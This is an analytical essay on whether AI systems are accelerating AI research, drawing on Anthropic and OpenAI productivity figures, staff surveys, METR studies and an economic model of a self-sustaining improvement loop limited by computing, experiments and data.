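Anthropic and OpenAI have published broader figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers the code that its Claude models write. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic added in September, which measures how much of the company's research and development Claude "leads". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the coding agents its researchers use. These are AI systems that can work through a task on their own.

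| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80 per cent in May 2026 |
| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1 per cent in February 2026 | 26 per cent in August 2026 |
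| OpenAI: running time of agents in the research organisation | less than one workday per human workday before June 2026 | 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 |

The first measure is the share of lines in Anthropic's production code that its records attribute to Claude. If code per engineer rose to eight times its 2024 level and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent was still 1.6 times the 2024 total. Engineers probably weren't typing more, since Anthropic explains that the remaining lines include some that other software generated, and that its records miss some of Claude's work. It also calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

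In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* made a similar criticism of the company's earlier staff surveys, citing METR's own research on how badly people answer such questions. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

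Anthropic's index of the work Claude "leads" uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, which means it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged it had no standard method to follow and that using AI to judge work AI produced is risky. The index also tracks who does the work without measuring how much the work achieves.

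OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By OpenAI's own figures, the intern needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents produced much more text in every category of research work in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up only a tiny fraction of that text.

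### From a finished task to a better model

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The same was true of the slow matrix multiplication that Leiserson and colleagues sped up. Specialists have worked for years on the code that trains leading models, so it probably leaves less room.

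Results from small experiments may also fail to carry over to large models. Anthropic had a group of AI agents research whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

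Someone also has to check the extra work. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and that staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. AI can do part of the checking. An automated reviewer that the company ran over old changes to its code caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the Claude website.

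Programmers elsewhere seem to lose much of the gain in a similar way. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI greatly increased coding activity, but software releases rose much less, and downloads did not rise to match. Downloads are a harsh test because the extra programs compete for the same users, but they are a better measure than lines of code of what people get out of the software.

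Some bottlenecks have eased. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Deciding what to do next may be the hardest part of the work to hand over to AI. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent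 of the time. The models are getting better at choosing, but the test doesn't show that they choose as well as researchers overall, because their higher scores came from moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

### The strength of the loop, step by step

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a gain in one model's ability adds to the ability of the next. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

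In their loop, more research effort leads to better algorithms, better algorithms lead to more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three links, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

To estimate how research effort affects algorithms, they compare the growth rates of effort and algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level, was tripling every year. Research effort was also roughly tripling, since the companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1, so in the long run 1 per cent more effort brings 1 per cent more efficiency.

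To estimate how algorithms affect ability, they use the relationship between the computing used to train a model and the model's score. A model trained with 1 per cent more computing scores about 0.065 points higher. They assume that an algorithm that is 1 per cent more efficient has the same effect, because it lets the same chips do 1 per cent more.

Nobody has properly measured the link from ability back to research effort, so the researchers calculate how strong it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each 1 per cent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a gain of one point needs about 15 per cent more efficiency, and therefore about 15 per cent more research effort. If each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, each gain leads to another at least as large, and the loop sustains itself. For example, Anthropic would have met this condition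 if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

They then estimate the actual figure from the staff poll. If AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025 and made people four times as productive 16 points later, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. This is below 15 per cent, so they conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain itself.

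At 9 per cent a point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. A gain of one point leads to further gains of 0.56, 0.32, 0.18 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. In the growth equation, the exponent e is also about 0.56 if doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their effort raises the rate by only 41 per cent, e is about 0.78. Both values of e are below 1, and the second is close to the 0.8 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips.

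The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The first row of this table is Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate, and each of the other rows replaces one number in that estimate with another that they mention.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain seen per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes research 4 times as productive | 15 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| AI makes research only twice as productive | 15 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
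| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who are a third of research spending | 15 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7 per cent | 9 per cent | 1.2 |

The second row uses the top of the range that technical workers gave in a METR survey. The third accounts for an AI company's heavy spending on computing, which doesn't become more productive just because the staff do. The last row uses a newer estimate that covers the whole process of building a model, including the training that follows the first stage. On that estimate, the loop would already sustain itself, but only if the fourfold gain were real. If AI only doubled productivity, the loop's strength would be about 0.6.

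Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so an average over 16 points may be out of date. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times over the last six. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but each of the last six points would have added nearly 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. The staff poll covered only one model, so it can't show whether this happened. That model was Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

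Ramez Naam, whose argument for a ceiling on intelligence Branwen attacked, is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figure implies only 1.8 times, while the third row of the table implies about 5 times. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much research as a whole speeds up when staff work faster.

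### Limits on computing power and experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and similar work, and the other 10 per cent on the final training of the models it released. If AI agents propose ten times as many experiments and the number of chips stays the same, each experiment has to be a tenth of the size or most of them have to wait.

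An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips were already scarce. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, one kind of training used 59 per cent less computing for Astra-class models, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. OpenAI also reports that each researcher who runs experiments now runs more of them, but its supply of computing has also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

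Experiments also take time. By Amdahl's law, agents that did everything else instantly would still have to wait for the results, unless they could learn the same thing from a shorter run.

It isn't clear how well clever ideas can substitute for computing. Economists have tried to estimate this from the companies' spending, but their results were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best new algorithms work mainly at large scale, which is a reason to doubt that ideas can substitute well. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which ability equals the amount of computing used in training, multiplied by either that same amount or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing, raising the quality from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

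But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with few chips, as university laboratories already do.

Agents may also run out of easy improvements. In a METR study from July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but hardly any more after spending a few thousand dollars on each attempt. People's early improvements cost more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns fell less as spending rose. The agents' results came from a single run, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The pattern fits a model of AI research that Cunningham and a co-author compare to apple-picking, in which agents quickly pick the apples on the low branches.

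The companies can relieve a shortage of chips by buying more, and better models help them raise the money. This is Kurzweil's second kind of feedback, which Cunningham and colleagues left out of their calculation. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but their spending still depends mostly on investors' expectations. New data centres also need electricity and local consent. Opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

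### A loop that stays inside the laboratory

Engelbart's laboratory built tools that suited its own programmers and few other people. Cunningham and colleagues think something similar could happen with AI. Agents learn most easily where a computer can check the answer, as it can when the task is to make a program faster. They might therefore become extremely good at improving algorithms, which would strengthen the feedback loop, but improve much less at work that a computer can't score.

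The loop could then sustain itself without doing much for the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though they say a narrow system might discover something with wide uses, such as a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples. AI has had little effect on ordinary firms so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

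### Has progress sped up?

If better AI speeds up AI research, AI should be improving faster than before. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI. Naam saw no acceleration and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July.

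In a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with the length of task that agents can complete inside OpenAI at least 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than forecasters had predicted from benchmarks. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. The slower growth is good evidence that benchmark trends exaggerate how much research agents can do by themselves. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because agents that need frequent help can still make their users much faster.

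Newer reports from Anthropic point the other way. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company acknowledged in November that it could be progressing twice as fast as in 2024–2025. His account is second-hand, and he had made a video on the dangers of superintelligence for the Midas Project, a campaign group. METR also published a report on Anthropic's progress that month. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by Noahpinion, quotes its conclusion that progress had accelerated in late 2025, and that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the report because it relies on private data and on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

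These reports don't necessarily contradict the September system card. If the pace had exactly doubled and AI had caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI would have raised the pace by 80 per cent, which is less than a doubling. But the reports make it harder to argue that nothing has changed.

A doubled pace could come from a one-time gain. If agents make research twice as productive and then stop improving, algorithmic efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, adding about 4.5 ECI points on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Progress looks faster while the models gain those points, then returns to its old rate. AI has then raised the level of ability but not its long-run growth rate, as the web seems to have done for American productivity after 1995.

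A damped loop that keeps working could produce the same doubling. At a strength of 0.5, efficiency eventually grows twice as fast as it would without the loop, as long as companies keep adding staff and chips at the old rate. If they stop, growth fades. The multiple rises as the loop approaches the threshold, reaching 4 at a strength of 0.75 and 10 at 0.9. A weak but strengthening loop would therefore look much like a one-time gain at first, and later produce faster growth.

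A year of faster progress is consistent with all of these possibilities. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each further unit of AI progress has taken more resources, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve very suddenly at AI research, as they did at mathematics. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than 50 per cent, that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2027. He also warns that the record is noisy, and that a small change in the estimated acceleration can change a forecast substantially.

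Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. They also want randomised trials inside the laboratories, in which some researchers get a newer model than others. A series of such trials could show whether each extra point of model ability adds more to research than the last.
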